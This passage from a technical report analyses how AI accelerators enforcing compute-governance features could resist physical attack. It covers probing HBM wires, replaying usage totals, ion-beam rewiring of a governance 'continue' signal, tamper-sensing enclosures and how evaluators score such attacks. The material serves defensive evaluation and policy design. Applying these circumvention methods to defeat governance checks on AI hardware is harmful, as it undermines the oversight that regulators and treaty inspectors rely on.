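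An unmodified accelerator could therefore pass a governance check on behalf of a modified one. Besides registering every accelerator, the regulator would need evidence that the registered chip had done the reported work. If that evidence came from the host processor, a $1,000 attack on the server's memory could undermine it even if the accelerator itself were secure.

Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope because it requires physical access, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. The companies designed these protections for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use the protections because they don't want to trust the operator. A regulator would also want protections that don't depend on trusting the operator.

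Nvidia aimed to protect against some physical attacks, although Keysight writes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them. In August 2025, two months before the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and gave probe boards on DDR memory as an example. But the white paper leaves encryption of the host's memory to the processor makers, so Nvidia was counting on a protection that Intel and AMD do not promise.

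Some of the affected services have since begun checking that a processor is in a trusted cloud data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. These checks make sense for a customer who trusts the cloud company, but they would not help a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner.

### From the processor die to the HBM stack

Each HBM stack rests on rows of tiny solder contacts. Signals pass from the stack's base die through these contacts into the silicon interposer or bridge, travel a few millimetres sideways, and rise through similar contacts into the edge of the processor die. The table compares typical figures for this arrangement and a DDR5 server module.

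| | DDR5 module | HBM in a B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Data lines | 64 | 1,024 per stack, 8,192 in all |
| Speed of each line | about 5 Gbit/s | about 8 Gbit/s |
| Distance between contacts | 0.85 mm | about 0.05 mm |
| Removable by hand | yes | no |

The speed per line follows from the B300's total memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second:

8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / 8,192 lines ≈ 7.8 × 10⁹ bits a second

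HBM is harder to probe than a DDR5 module because its contacts are roughly fifteen times closer together and lie underneath the dies, with no socket to accept a probe board. Signal speed adds little protection, since HBM's signals are not much faster than those on a DDR5 module.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has even denser memory connections. Its HBM4 memory has 2,048 data lines per stack, or 16,384 across eight stacks. Nvidia states a total bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes a second, which is almost 11 gigabits a second per line.

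An attacker may not need to tap every line, because a B300 stack is divided into 32 largely independent channels of 32 data lines each. Tapping one channel's data, command and address lines would reveal everything stored in that channel. The attacker would then have to steer the secret into it, as in TEE.fail.

HBM also makes it harder to steal data left in memory. Memory cells keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and Lee and colleagues describe "cold-boot" attacks in which someone moves a module to another computer and reads it there. An attacker would have to melt the solder to remove an HBM stack, and the heat would make the memory lose its contents faster.

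The other form of cold-boot attack restarts the machine with software that reads the leftover data, so it doesn't require removing anything. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode counters it by erasing the memory at a reset. The HBM standard provides test connections for manufacturers. If any of these could still read memory in a finished accelerator, an attacker could use them to bypass the package's protection, so a laboratory should check them early.

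### What Nvidia encrypts

In confidential-computing mode, the H100 encrypts its traffic with the host processor, but not its traffic with other accelerators or with its own HBM.

| Connection | H100 (2022) | Blackwell, including the B300 | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the host processor | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| To other accelerators | not encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
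| To the HBM | not encrypted | no encryption described | "protected", with no mention of encryption |

The H100 protects its HBM with access control. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip can reserve about 90% of the memory as a protected region and block direct access from outside. This stops hostile software and other devices in the server, but it would not stop an attacker from probing the memory wires with a needle.

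Gu's team, from IBM and Ohio State University, explains that the HBM is not encrypted because, under the threat model, opening the package to probe it is considered highly impractical. Nvidia likewise excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from scope in its white paper. Leaving the HBM unencrypted lets it run at full speed and makes sense for a cloud customer whose main worry is a dishonest administrator. But a threat model only defines which attacks the designers set out to stop. Lee and colleagues go further, writing that snooping and tampering on the memory bus are "not applicable" when the memory is in the package. That claim is too strong when the attacker is an owner with a laboratory.

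The Blackwell white paper's detailed descriptions of encryption concern data moving into and out of the GPU, which the chip decrypts before processing. One sentence does mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", which might suggest encrypted HBM.

The announcements for Rubin are no clearer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Rubin protects GPU memory, which could again mean access control. VentureBeat reports that Rubin "encrypts every bus", but the buses it names are links between processors. SiliconANGLE (2026) also describes encryption between GPUs and CPUs. None of these statements establishes that Rubin encrypts or authenticates its HBM traffic. Other accelerator makers may have chosen differently, so a buyer would need a specific answer about each product.

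### What it would cost to encrypt HBM

A rough calculation suggests that basic encryption would take little chip area. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 8 terabytes a second is 500 billion blocks a second. A circuit that encrypts one block per clock cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 2 billion blocks a second, so a B300 would need 250 of them. At an assumed million transistors each, the circuits would use about 0.1% of the chip's 208 billion transistors. They would also use power and slightly delay every memory access.

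This would hide the data but could leave the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. Stronger protection requires a value that changes with each write, so that the same data encrypts differently each time, and a check code that reveals alterations. If these took eight extra bytes for every 64 bytes of data, they would occupy one ninth of the memory, or 32 of the B300's 288 gigabytes, and could use about 0.9 terabytes a second of its bandwidth. Few customers would accept that loss to prevent an attack that nobody has shown on their hardware.

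A governance feature needs much less protected memory. Its keys, licences and usage totals might fit in a few megabytes, well within the 512 megabytes that Intel's older design could fully protect. Designers could therefore fully protect those few megabytes and leave the model's data unencrypted. Detecting old copies of the protected data would still require storing a small amount of data on the processor die, such as the fingerprint that Qualcomm's security block keeps for this purpose.

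### Opening the package and keeping it alive

To read HBM traffic, an attacker has to expose the wires without stopping the accelerator. Power arrives from below through the substrate, so digging in from that side would cut it. The dies cover most of the wiring from above, leaving only narrow gaps between them. The package also combines silicon with organic materials that expand by different amounts when heated, so removing its stiffening frame could let it bend and crack the tiny contacts.

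Touching a wire could itself disturb the signal. At 7.8 gigabits a second, each bit lasts 128 picoseconds. Suppose a needle adds one picofarad of capacitance to a line with a resistance of 50 ohms:

delay constant = 50 ohms × 1 picofarad = 50 picoseconds

The signal would then need about 115 picoseconds to reach 90% of its new level, almost as long as the bit lasts. At a tenth of the speed, the bit would last 1,280 picoseconds and the needle would hardly matter. ENISA suggests slowing the memory as a workaround, and the WireTap team did this on a server. On an accelerator, the workaround would depend on whether the owner could change the memory speed without breaking the firmware's signature checks.

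Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, write that attacks of this kind carry a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. This is plausible, but they give no measured failure rate. Manufacturers have experience opening advanced packages to find out why products fail. They can X-ray the internal structure without opening the package, or cut the package apart to inspect one connection. An attacker's task is harder because thousands of other connections must keep working.

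A laboratory would need to know both what fraction of packages survive opening and what fraction of those still run with a probe attached. With invented rates of one in five and one in two, the attacker would use an average of ten accelerators per success, costing $300,000 to $400,000. An attacker might accept that cost to extract a secret shared by a whole fleet, but not to unlock accelerators one at a time.

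### Scoring an attack on the HBM wires

The accelerator package fits ENISA's description of a chip-on-chip design with a critical dependency, which scored 24 points in ENISA's laser example. An accelerator cannot do useful work without its HBM, and the connections between them are too fine and fast to rebuild easily. ENISA's examples of medium effort include mapping several hundred connections over more than a week. A B300 has 8,192 HBM data lines, not counting its other connections.

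But in ENISA's example the attacker removes one chip to reach another. With unencrypted HBM, the wires between the chips are also a target, and the package is their main protection against physical attack. The rules don't clearly cover this case. ENISA's high-effort category covers packages that the developer does not claim as a security function. If the developer does claim the package as one, a laboratory might score opening it under the ordinary factors instead.

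The table below scores the same attack, recording a secret from one HBM channel, in three ways. All three are illustrations.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Package outside the target | Package points only | Package as a security function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 |
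| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 11 + 10 | 13 + 14 | 18 + 22 |
| **Total** | **21, Enhanced-Basic** | **27, Moderate** | **40, High** |

The first column covers only the work of recording and interpreting the signals, assuming the wires are already accessible. The second adds the maximum 6 points for the package. The third includes opening the package like any other part of the attack, with more than a month in each phase, several kinds of expert, more than nine accelerators and a bespoke machine. The attacker does the same work in all three cases, but the result ranges from a clear fail at AVA_VAN.5 to a comfortable pass.

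The third column probably reflects the physical difficulty best. The 6-point limit is sensible when a package merely covers a weak chip, because an attacker may find an easier way in, but it makes less sense when reaching the wires is most of the attack. Even so, a laboratory should not award 40 points based on a diagram alone. ENISA accepts that evaluators may need the developer's information and outside specialists to judge an unfamiliar package. For accelerators, these specialists would probably come from packaging companies and memory makers. The High rating would be based on their opinion until someone has tried the attack on real accelerators.

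### Checks that refuse a replaced stack

An attacker could also separate the processor from a stack and connect different memory, or put a device between them that changes the data. A pairing check would make the processor reject any stack it was not paired with at the factory. ENISA says that if a chip checks for its external components, the evaluation has to consider how an attacker could get around the check. A good pairing check could therefore add points to the 6 for the package.

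How much it would help depends on its design:

| Defence | Listening to traffic | Changing data | Restoring an old copy | Replacing a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number check | no protection | no protection | no protection | works until someone copies the number |
| Secret key in the stack, checked at start-up | no protection | no protection | no protection | refuses a false stack |
| Repeatable encryption, as on the servers | hides values but not repeats | scrambles the result | no protection | no protection |
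| Fresh encryption with integrity checks | hides values and repeats | detects it | detects it if the latest state is on the processor | the false stack gains nothing |

A pairing check therefore cannot replace encryption, because an attacker who taps the wires between two genuine parts leaves both in place, and they would still pass. The check would be most useful against an owner who damaged a stack while opening the package and wanted to replace it. It would also make legitimate repairs harder, though manufacturers rarely expect anyone to replace a single HBM stack.

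The memory's speed could also serve as a rough check. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a method in which a remote party gives the GPU a task that requires fast access to data in its own memory. A GPU that has to fetch the data from elsewhere responds late. The same idea might expose an accelerator whose owner had slowed its HBM to tap it, if the regulator happened to run the test while the memory was slowed. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indications of use, not as proof against a determined attacker.

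### A barrier for some attacks and a target for others

HBM makes it much harder to copy or change data on its way to memory. A hobbyist can do this with a plug-in module, but with HBM it takes a specialised laboratory, and repeating the work on thousands of accelerators would probably cost more than the accelerators are worth. However, HBM does not cover the exposed back of the processor die, so an attacker can aim a laser or an electromagnetic coil at the security block without moving the memory stacks.

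HBM is also a target if it stores anything important to the governance feature unencrypted. Gu and colleagues note that GPU memory may contain the keys that protect data in transit. If a usage total were in HBM, an owner who reached the wires could restore an older value. If security firmware ran from HBM, the owner might change it after it had passed the signature check. Either attack could succeed without exposing the signing key on the processor die.

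Designers can avoid most of this by keeping governance data on the processor die, or by encrypting it before it goes to HBM and protecting it against modification and replacement with old copies. The memory would then be "passive" in the sense of the phone-chip protection profile, and the laboratory would not have to open the package to show that the governance data was safe there. The security of the model's own data would still depend on the package. This matters less for metering, since the owner is usually allowed to see that data, than it would if the accelerator were running another company's model or an inspector's confidential test.

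## Tamper-detecting enclosures, from bank security modules to AI servers

An accelerator's package makes its memory wires hard to reach, but doesn't react when someone opens it. Banks keep their most valuable keys in a device that does, the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a small computer in a sturdy case that handles keys and customers' PINs, and erases the keys if anyone breaks in. European certification bodies rate such devices with a second attack-potential method, and researchers have proposed similar enclosures for AI accelerators.

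### The security-box method

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has annexes on HSMs and on tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours. It is based on the Joint Interpretation Library's 2023 document of the same title, which also covers payment terminals and smart meters. As with smartcards, the laboratory scores the identification and exploitation of an attack, then adds the points.

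| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | up to a day | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | up to a week | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | up to a month | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | over a month | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | expert | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | multiple expert | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Knowledge of the target | public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
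| | restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | sensitive | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Samples | without final firmware | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | functional, but not usable in real service | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | fully operational | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | specialized | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
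| | easy (under an hour) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | moderate (under a day) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | difficult (a week or more) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| | none | not exploitable | not exploitable | not exploitable |

The sample points are for one device. The laboratory multiplies them by 1.5 for two devices, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten. A product reaches Basic at 14 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16, Moderate at 25 and High at 35.

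Before scoring an attack, the laboratory considers whether it takes place at the scale of the whole device and its case, the circuit boards inside, or the interior of a chip. This scale adds no points itself, but it determines how precise the attacker's tools must be.

This table's sample row suits accelerators much better than the smartcard table's. Using nine working devices in each phase scores 32 points in this table and zero in the smartcard table. If an attack ruins eight accelerators for every one it unlocks, those losses would therefore add to its rating.

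The window of opportunity, which has no equivalent in the smartcard table, measures how long the attacker needs access to the device while someone might notice. Random inspections of a data centre could add points for this factor, but only against an owner who wants to avoid being caught.

Expertise earns fewer points than on the smartcard table, with one expert in both phases scoring 5 instead of 9. ENISA lists focused ion beams as specialized equipment in this method, whereas a high-end one is bespoke in the smartcard method. Time is measured in working hours, with 180 to the month, and the laboratory divides unattended machine time by three.

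The method is less developed in other ways. It has no official worked examples yet, and its advice on rating software attacks is still to come.

### Attacks on the box

ENISA lists attacks on each layer of the device, along with hints about what makes them harder.

| Layer | What the attacker tries to do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Covers and seals | open them without leaving marks, or machine through them | better seals, and less room for error |
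| Sensors | bypass, blind or remove them | small sensors inside chips |
| Sensor network | read or falsify its signals | encrypted signals |
| Potting (solid resin around the circuits) | dissolve it or remove it layer by layer | a sensing wire with similar chemistry to the resin |
| Mesh | bridge its tracks, then make a hole | tracks that resemble the insulation around them |
| Anti-tamper processor | disable it before it can respond | a layout that X-rays don't reveal |
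| Backup battery | cut off its power | very fast key erasure |

A good box also weakens attacks that don't involve opening it. ENISA expects a laboratory to measure power use at the box's external connections and electromagnetic signals outside its walls. For an accelerator, this could mean measuring at the supply cable, where a key would probably be much harder to extract than close to the circuit. A box around the voltage regulators would block the cheap attack on AMD's security processor, and one that enclosed the host's memory would block the probe boards.

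The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, specifies protections for each of four levels instead of adding up an attacker's effort. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when it detects tampering at removable covers or doors. At level 4, detection and response must cover the entire enclosure, and the module must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures and against fault injection.

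Products at the two levels can differ greatly. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes an Amazon module with level 3 physical security as a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767, certified at level 4, has a sensing envelope, as well as voltage and temperature monitors. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily.

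### IBM's coprocessors

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors developed from simpler hardware security modules (HSMs) used by banks. Early HSMs powered their key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. An attacker could avoid the switches by cutting through the case. Manufacturers added more sensors, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable them on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products sealed the core in hard resin and kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside it, but a patient attacker could still scrape the resin away.

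IBM therefore surrounded the core with a sensor. In the 4758, the leading commercial product of the early 2000s, four overlapping zigzag conductors run through a urethane sheet. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so an attacker has trouble even finding the conductors. If a cut breaks a conductor, the module erases its keys. Aluminium shielding inside the sheet blocks electromagnetic signals, and a filter on the power supply removes the frequencies that could reveal the module's calculations.

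Keys can be hard to erase. Below about −20 °C, static memory can keep its contents for several seconds without power, so an attacker might freeze the module before cutting into it. Good modules therefore have temperature alarms, but cold during shipping can also set these off. Aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that arrived dead. Memory can also retain an imprint of a key it has held for years. In one security module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-up.

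The group tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. But they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of legitimate commands that made the module leak PINs or keys. Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. They are probably referring to a software attack of this kind.

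Five years of failed attacks by a skilled university group are better evidence than a certificate alone. But the group did not have a state's budget, and a state that succeeded would have no reason to publish its method. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Cheaper designs have already failed. In 2018 Skorobogatov exposed a live chip in a Vasco login device, showing that a good laboratory can get past sensing wires set in resin.

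IBM's enclosure also has far less heat to remove than an accelerator's. The 4767 is a PCI Express card, and a PCI Express slot supplies at most 75 watts, so unless the card has a separate power cable, it can't give off more heat than that. A B300 can give off nearly 19 times as much.

### A box around an accelerator

The best-known proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that holds one or more AI chips, all their memory, and a "guarantee processor" that checks how the owner uses the chips. If its sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secrets on the AI chips and the guarantee processor. It can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chips. The tamper circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Without that separation,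 a hacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor might be able to destroy an entire fleet of chips.

Ansari warns that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. The enclosure would have to cover more than that processor. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is about protecting valuable AI models, calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's compute cores.

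Designers have three main ways to sense an intrusion:

- A mesh like IBM's detects changes in electrical resistance or capacitance. It can react within milliseconds but needs a battery to keep working when the main power is off.
- A cover can generate a key from its own physical structure, using what engineers call a physical unclonable function. Drilling into the cover changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the right key.
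- Radio sensing compares the way signals travel inside a metal case with an earlier reference measurement. It also needs a battery.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring the key-generating cover because it could avoid the complication of a battery. However, Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the cover might take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks. Another limitation is that losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator can't run without something the key decrypts. If the encrypted item were firmware common to every chip, one leaked copy could unlock all of the chips.

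Responses to tampering range from mild to drastic. According to Thales's *Tamper Protection*, Luna modules lock after a tamper event until an authorised person clears it. For a governance feature, that person could not work for the hardware's owner. At the other extreme, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, reports eight tests of small explosive charges on an older Nvidia GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or gave unclear results. Such a product would need permits and safe containment, and a false alarm could endanger a technician. On-chip fuses seem much more practical, though manufacturers can't add them to existing accelerators.

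### Radio sensing in working computers

Radio sensing has the most detailed public test results. Staat and colleagues drilled holes in the lid of a working server and had a robot insert needles through them. Over ten days, their system reliably detected needles one millimetre thick inserted to a depth of 40 millimetres, almost halfway through the 90-millimetre-high case. In an empty metal box, it detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. Fans and temperature changes made detection harder in the working server, and an AI server produces much more heat.

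The original system used a very wide band of radio frequencies, which could interfere with other equipment. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a panel of 64 reflectors, each of which can change how it reflects the signal. They inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick at 250 positions in a working desktop computer. With a bandwidth of 7 gigahertz, the system missed none of the insertions. With 20 megahertz and the panel in one fixed setting, it missed 77%. In a second test at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%, depending on the panel's setting. They report that tuning the panel makes a 20-megahertz system workable and less sensitive to moving fans.

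The panel also makes deception harder. The 2021 study assumed that an attacker could not predict how a needle would change the signal. But a data centre's owner could practise on an identical server, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues assume an attacker who can do this. They defend against it by continually changing the panel's settings in ways the attacker can't predict.

These tests involved metal needles and ordinary computers. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on a complete enclosure around a working AI accelerator. Companies are developing enclosures for AI hardware. NLnet, a foundation that funds open technology, supports an HSM called Yanartas whose complete design will be public. HSM makers usually keep such details secret, so an open design would make it easier for both sides in a governance agreement to check the device.

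### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

Petrie and Aarne use Nvidia's B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts, as their example of the cooling problem. The temperature difference across a layer of material is:

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *d* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose a sensing layer is one millimetre of plastic with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Around a 25-watt card with 200 square centimetres of surface, it would add about 6 °C. Between a 1,200-watt chip and its cooling plate, with only 16 square centimetres of silicon, the formula gives 3,750 °C, so the chip would fail almost at once. To add no more than 10 °C, the plastic would have to be thinner than three micrometres. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

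A mesh built on a thin piece of silicon would be much better. Silicon conducts heat several hundred times as well as plastic, so a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would raise the chip's temperature by less than 1 °C, not counting any rise from the extra joints. The mesh would also cover the exposed back of the die, where optical attacks enter. However, the manufacturer would have to build it into the package.

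The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the box and pipe the coolant through the wall. Removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C, which requires pipes far wider than the needles in the radio tests. Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer inside the pipe, or a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. The closed loop leaves no open path for a tool, but its pump and seals would be inside a box that nobody is supposed to open. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any direct line of sight, and radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape.

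### Repairs and false alarms

A larger box is easier to design and has more room for cooling, but is more likely to need repair. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed server tray with four accelerators would have an 81% chance of getting through a year without a failure, while a sealed rack of 72 would have a 2.5% chance. After four years, about 13 of the 72 would have failed. The owner could buy spare capacity in advance, but some network layouts work poorly when accelerators are missing.

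A radio-sensing enclosure can be opened for repair and resealed, because the system can take a new reference measurement. Someone other than the owner would have to supervise the repair, because the owner could otherwise install a probe and make it part of the new reference. Keeping pumps, fans and power supplies outside would reduce how often the enclosure has to be opened, as it did for bank modules, though voltage regulators close to the chip should stay inside.

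False alarms could be as troublesome as repairs. The table shows an illustrative fleet of 10,000 accelerators, each worth $30,000 and housed in its own enclosure. It assumes that every alarm permanently disables the chip.

| Average time between false alarms on one device | False alarms in the fleet each year | Hardware lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | $30 million |
| 100 years | 100 | $3 million |
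| 1,000 years | 10 | $300,000 |

At one false alarm per device every 100 years (the middle row), the owner would lose about 4% of the fleet's value over four years. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% is significant normally, and 5% is significant when regulation requires the system, so this loss might be just tolerable in a regulated industry.

Sensors would have to be extremely reliable to achieve even that. If each device took one measurement a second, the fleet would take 315 billion a year, so 100 false alarms would mean one in about three billion measurements. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set their alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in their experiment, but it compared only 250 needle positions, too few to establish such a low rate. A real system could require several suspicious measurements in a row before it reacted, but that would give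 an attacker more time.

False alarms also make real attacks harder to recognise. If the owner tampered with ten devices in a year and the fleet also had 100 false alarms, only one alarm in eleven would come from tampering. An inspector who kept finding harmless faults might begin to accept the owner's explanations. A lock that an inspector can clear would save the hardware, but each alarm would still need a proper investigation.

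Putting 72 accelerators in one box wouldn't necessarily reduce the losses. If the false-alarm rate per box stayed the same, there would be only one or two false alarms a year, but each would disable 72 accelerators, so the average loss would still be about 100 accelerators a year.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The choice of boundary decides which attacks the enclosure can stop.

| Boundary | What stays outside | Cooling | After a failure | Suitable method |
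|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | regulators, links and the host's memory | sensor must be very thin or conduct heat well | replace one accelerator | smartcard |
| Accelerator board | the host and its memory | coolant crosses the wall | replace one board | security-box |
| Server tray | links between trays | coolant crosses the wall | open or replace several accelerators | security-box |
| Rack | links to other racks | large coolant or air openings | use spares or open the rack | security-box, with new guidance |

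Enclosing the tray looks like the best compromise for a governance feature that relies on the host processor. The enclosure would cover the regulators and the host's memory while limiting how many accelerators one failure affects. Links that leave the tray would need encryption. If the feature doesn't rely on the host, a board-level box would be easier to replace.

Some proposals move the boundary out to the whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data connection between the accelerators and the outside world. The taps would record short fingerprints of the traffic, which an inspector could later compare with the work the owner declared. Individual accelerators wouldn't need to be sealed. The taps wouldn't directly prevent undeclared work, but they would make it harder to get the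 results out. The scheme also depends on guards or monitoring to make sure there are no hidden connections. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections to block such connections. Based on three weeks of research, it estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price.

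Neither attack-rating method suits a boundary that large, because its security depends on guards and inspectors as much as on hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also draws the security boundary around the whole facility, but to protect AI models from hostile states rather than to restrain the data centre's operator.

### Scoring the chip and the box together

A combined evaluation would use the smartcard method for the small security block and the security-box method for everything around it. The table below gives three illustrative scores for the earlier attack, which uses a high-end ion beam to rewire an accelerator's "continue" signal.

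| Points (identification + exploitation) | Smartcard table, no enclosure | Security-box table, no enclosure | Security-box table, good enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 2 + 3 | 5 + 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 8 + 4 | 16 + 4 |
| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| Window of opportunity | not scored | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
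| Subtotals | 15 + 14 | 18 + 14 | 31 + 20 |
| **Total** | **29, Moderate** | **32, Moderate** | **51, High** |

Without an enclosure, the attack's score is 2 points short of High on one scale and 3 points short on the other. The middle column assumes the attacker needs three or four working accelerators to develop the attack and one to repeat it. The last column assumes five to ten for development, because the enclosure disables some of them. It also assumes the attacker needs experts in both enclosures and chips, as well as two different sets of specialized equipment, which together count as bespoke equipment.

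A poor enclosure would add much less. If an ion-beam expert could get past a lid switch in an hour, the score would probably stay at 32. Inspections might help more. If repeating the attack meant removing an accelerator for a week and inspectors might notice, the window of opportunity would add 5 points, bringing the total to 37 and the rating to High even without an enclosure. The accelerator would lose those points if the owner stopped letting inspectors in.

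The laboratory should still require the security block to reach 31 points on the smartcard scale without counting the enclosure. Otherwise a strong enclosure could make up for a weak block in the rating, and one successful break-in might expose a key that works everywhere. The laboratory would also have to test the commands that cross the enclosure's boundary, since the attacks on IBM's module used commands the module was designed to accept.

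There is some precedent for certifying a device to both kinds of standard. According to ProvenRun's *ProvenBox*, the company's security appliance has both a Common Criteria certificate with AVA_VAN.5 and a FIPS 140-2 level 4 certificate. However, the two certificates may cover different parts of the appliance, and the appliance is much simpler than an AI server. Two laboratories also shared the evaluation of an early Qualcomm security block, so a smartcard laboratory and an HSM laboratory could likewise share the evaluation of an accelerator. They would have to agree which of them tests the circuits between the certified block and the enclosure, because the "continue" signal runs through those circuits.

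## How strong a governed accelerator must be

An accelerator with a well-made security block and enclosure might reach High on both rating scales. That level of resistance could be more than enough against a company that fears inspectors but too little against a state that has decided to break a treaty.

### Attackers who fear discovery and attackers who don't

O'Gara and colleagues sort attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear being caught. They take their three classes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Open attackers spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

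Petrie and Aarne apply the covert and open classes to the owners that a flexHEG enclosure might have to restrain. They also include outsiders who want to steal an AI model.

| Attacker | Would discovery deter it? | Likely scale | What the hardware needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company evading domestic rules | yes | a few trusted employees and a few chips | tamper evidence |
| State secretly breaking a treaty | yes | hundreds of specialists | tamper evidence, and a design without planted weaknesses |
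| State openly breaking a treaty | no | thousands of experts and a whole fleet | a response that disables the chip in time |
| Outsider stealing a model | varies | one device may be enough | protection for the secrets in every device |

Companies can sometimes keep larger secrets than the table suggests. Petrie and Aarne themselves cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests.

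Ansari sorts attackers by resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could add side-channel and voltage attacks on selected chips, and states could edit circuits with an ion beam. For the first two groups, Ansari wants cheating to cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari would accept attacks being possible if they left evidence that inspectors could find.

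This probably underrates companies. A leading AI developer may train on more than 100,000 accelerators, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and could easily pay for the kind of laboratory work that Tarnovsky did with a small firm. Ansari's standard for states also fits only a state that wants to hide what it is doing, because evidence of tampering is of little use against one that has announced it is leaving the treaty.

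A 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance, which Ansari quotes, is more cautious about existing chips. It says the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The features make a restriction incrementally harder to get around, and RAND calls for more research into keeping such features secure when an adversary has the chip.

Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough if cheating would cost most actors more than they would gain. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware "tamper-resistant" if an attack is beyond some attackers' budgets, and "tamper-proof" only if an attack is beyond the means of every relevant attacker. A laboratory would have to convert any of these standards into points before it could pass or fail a chip.

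### Certificates and pending law

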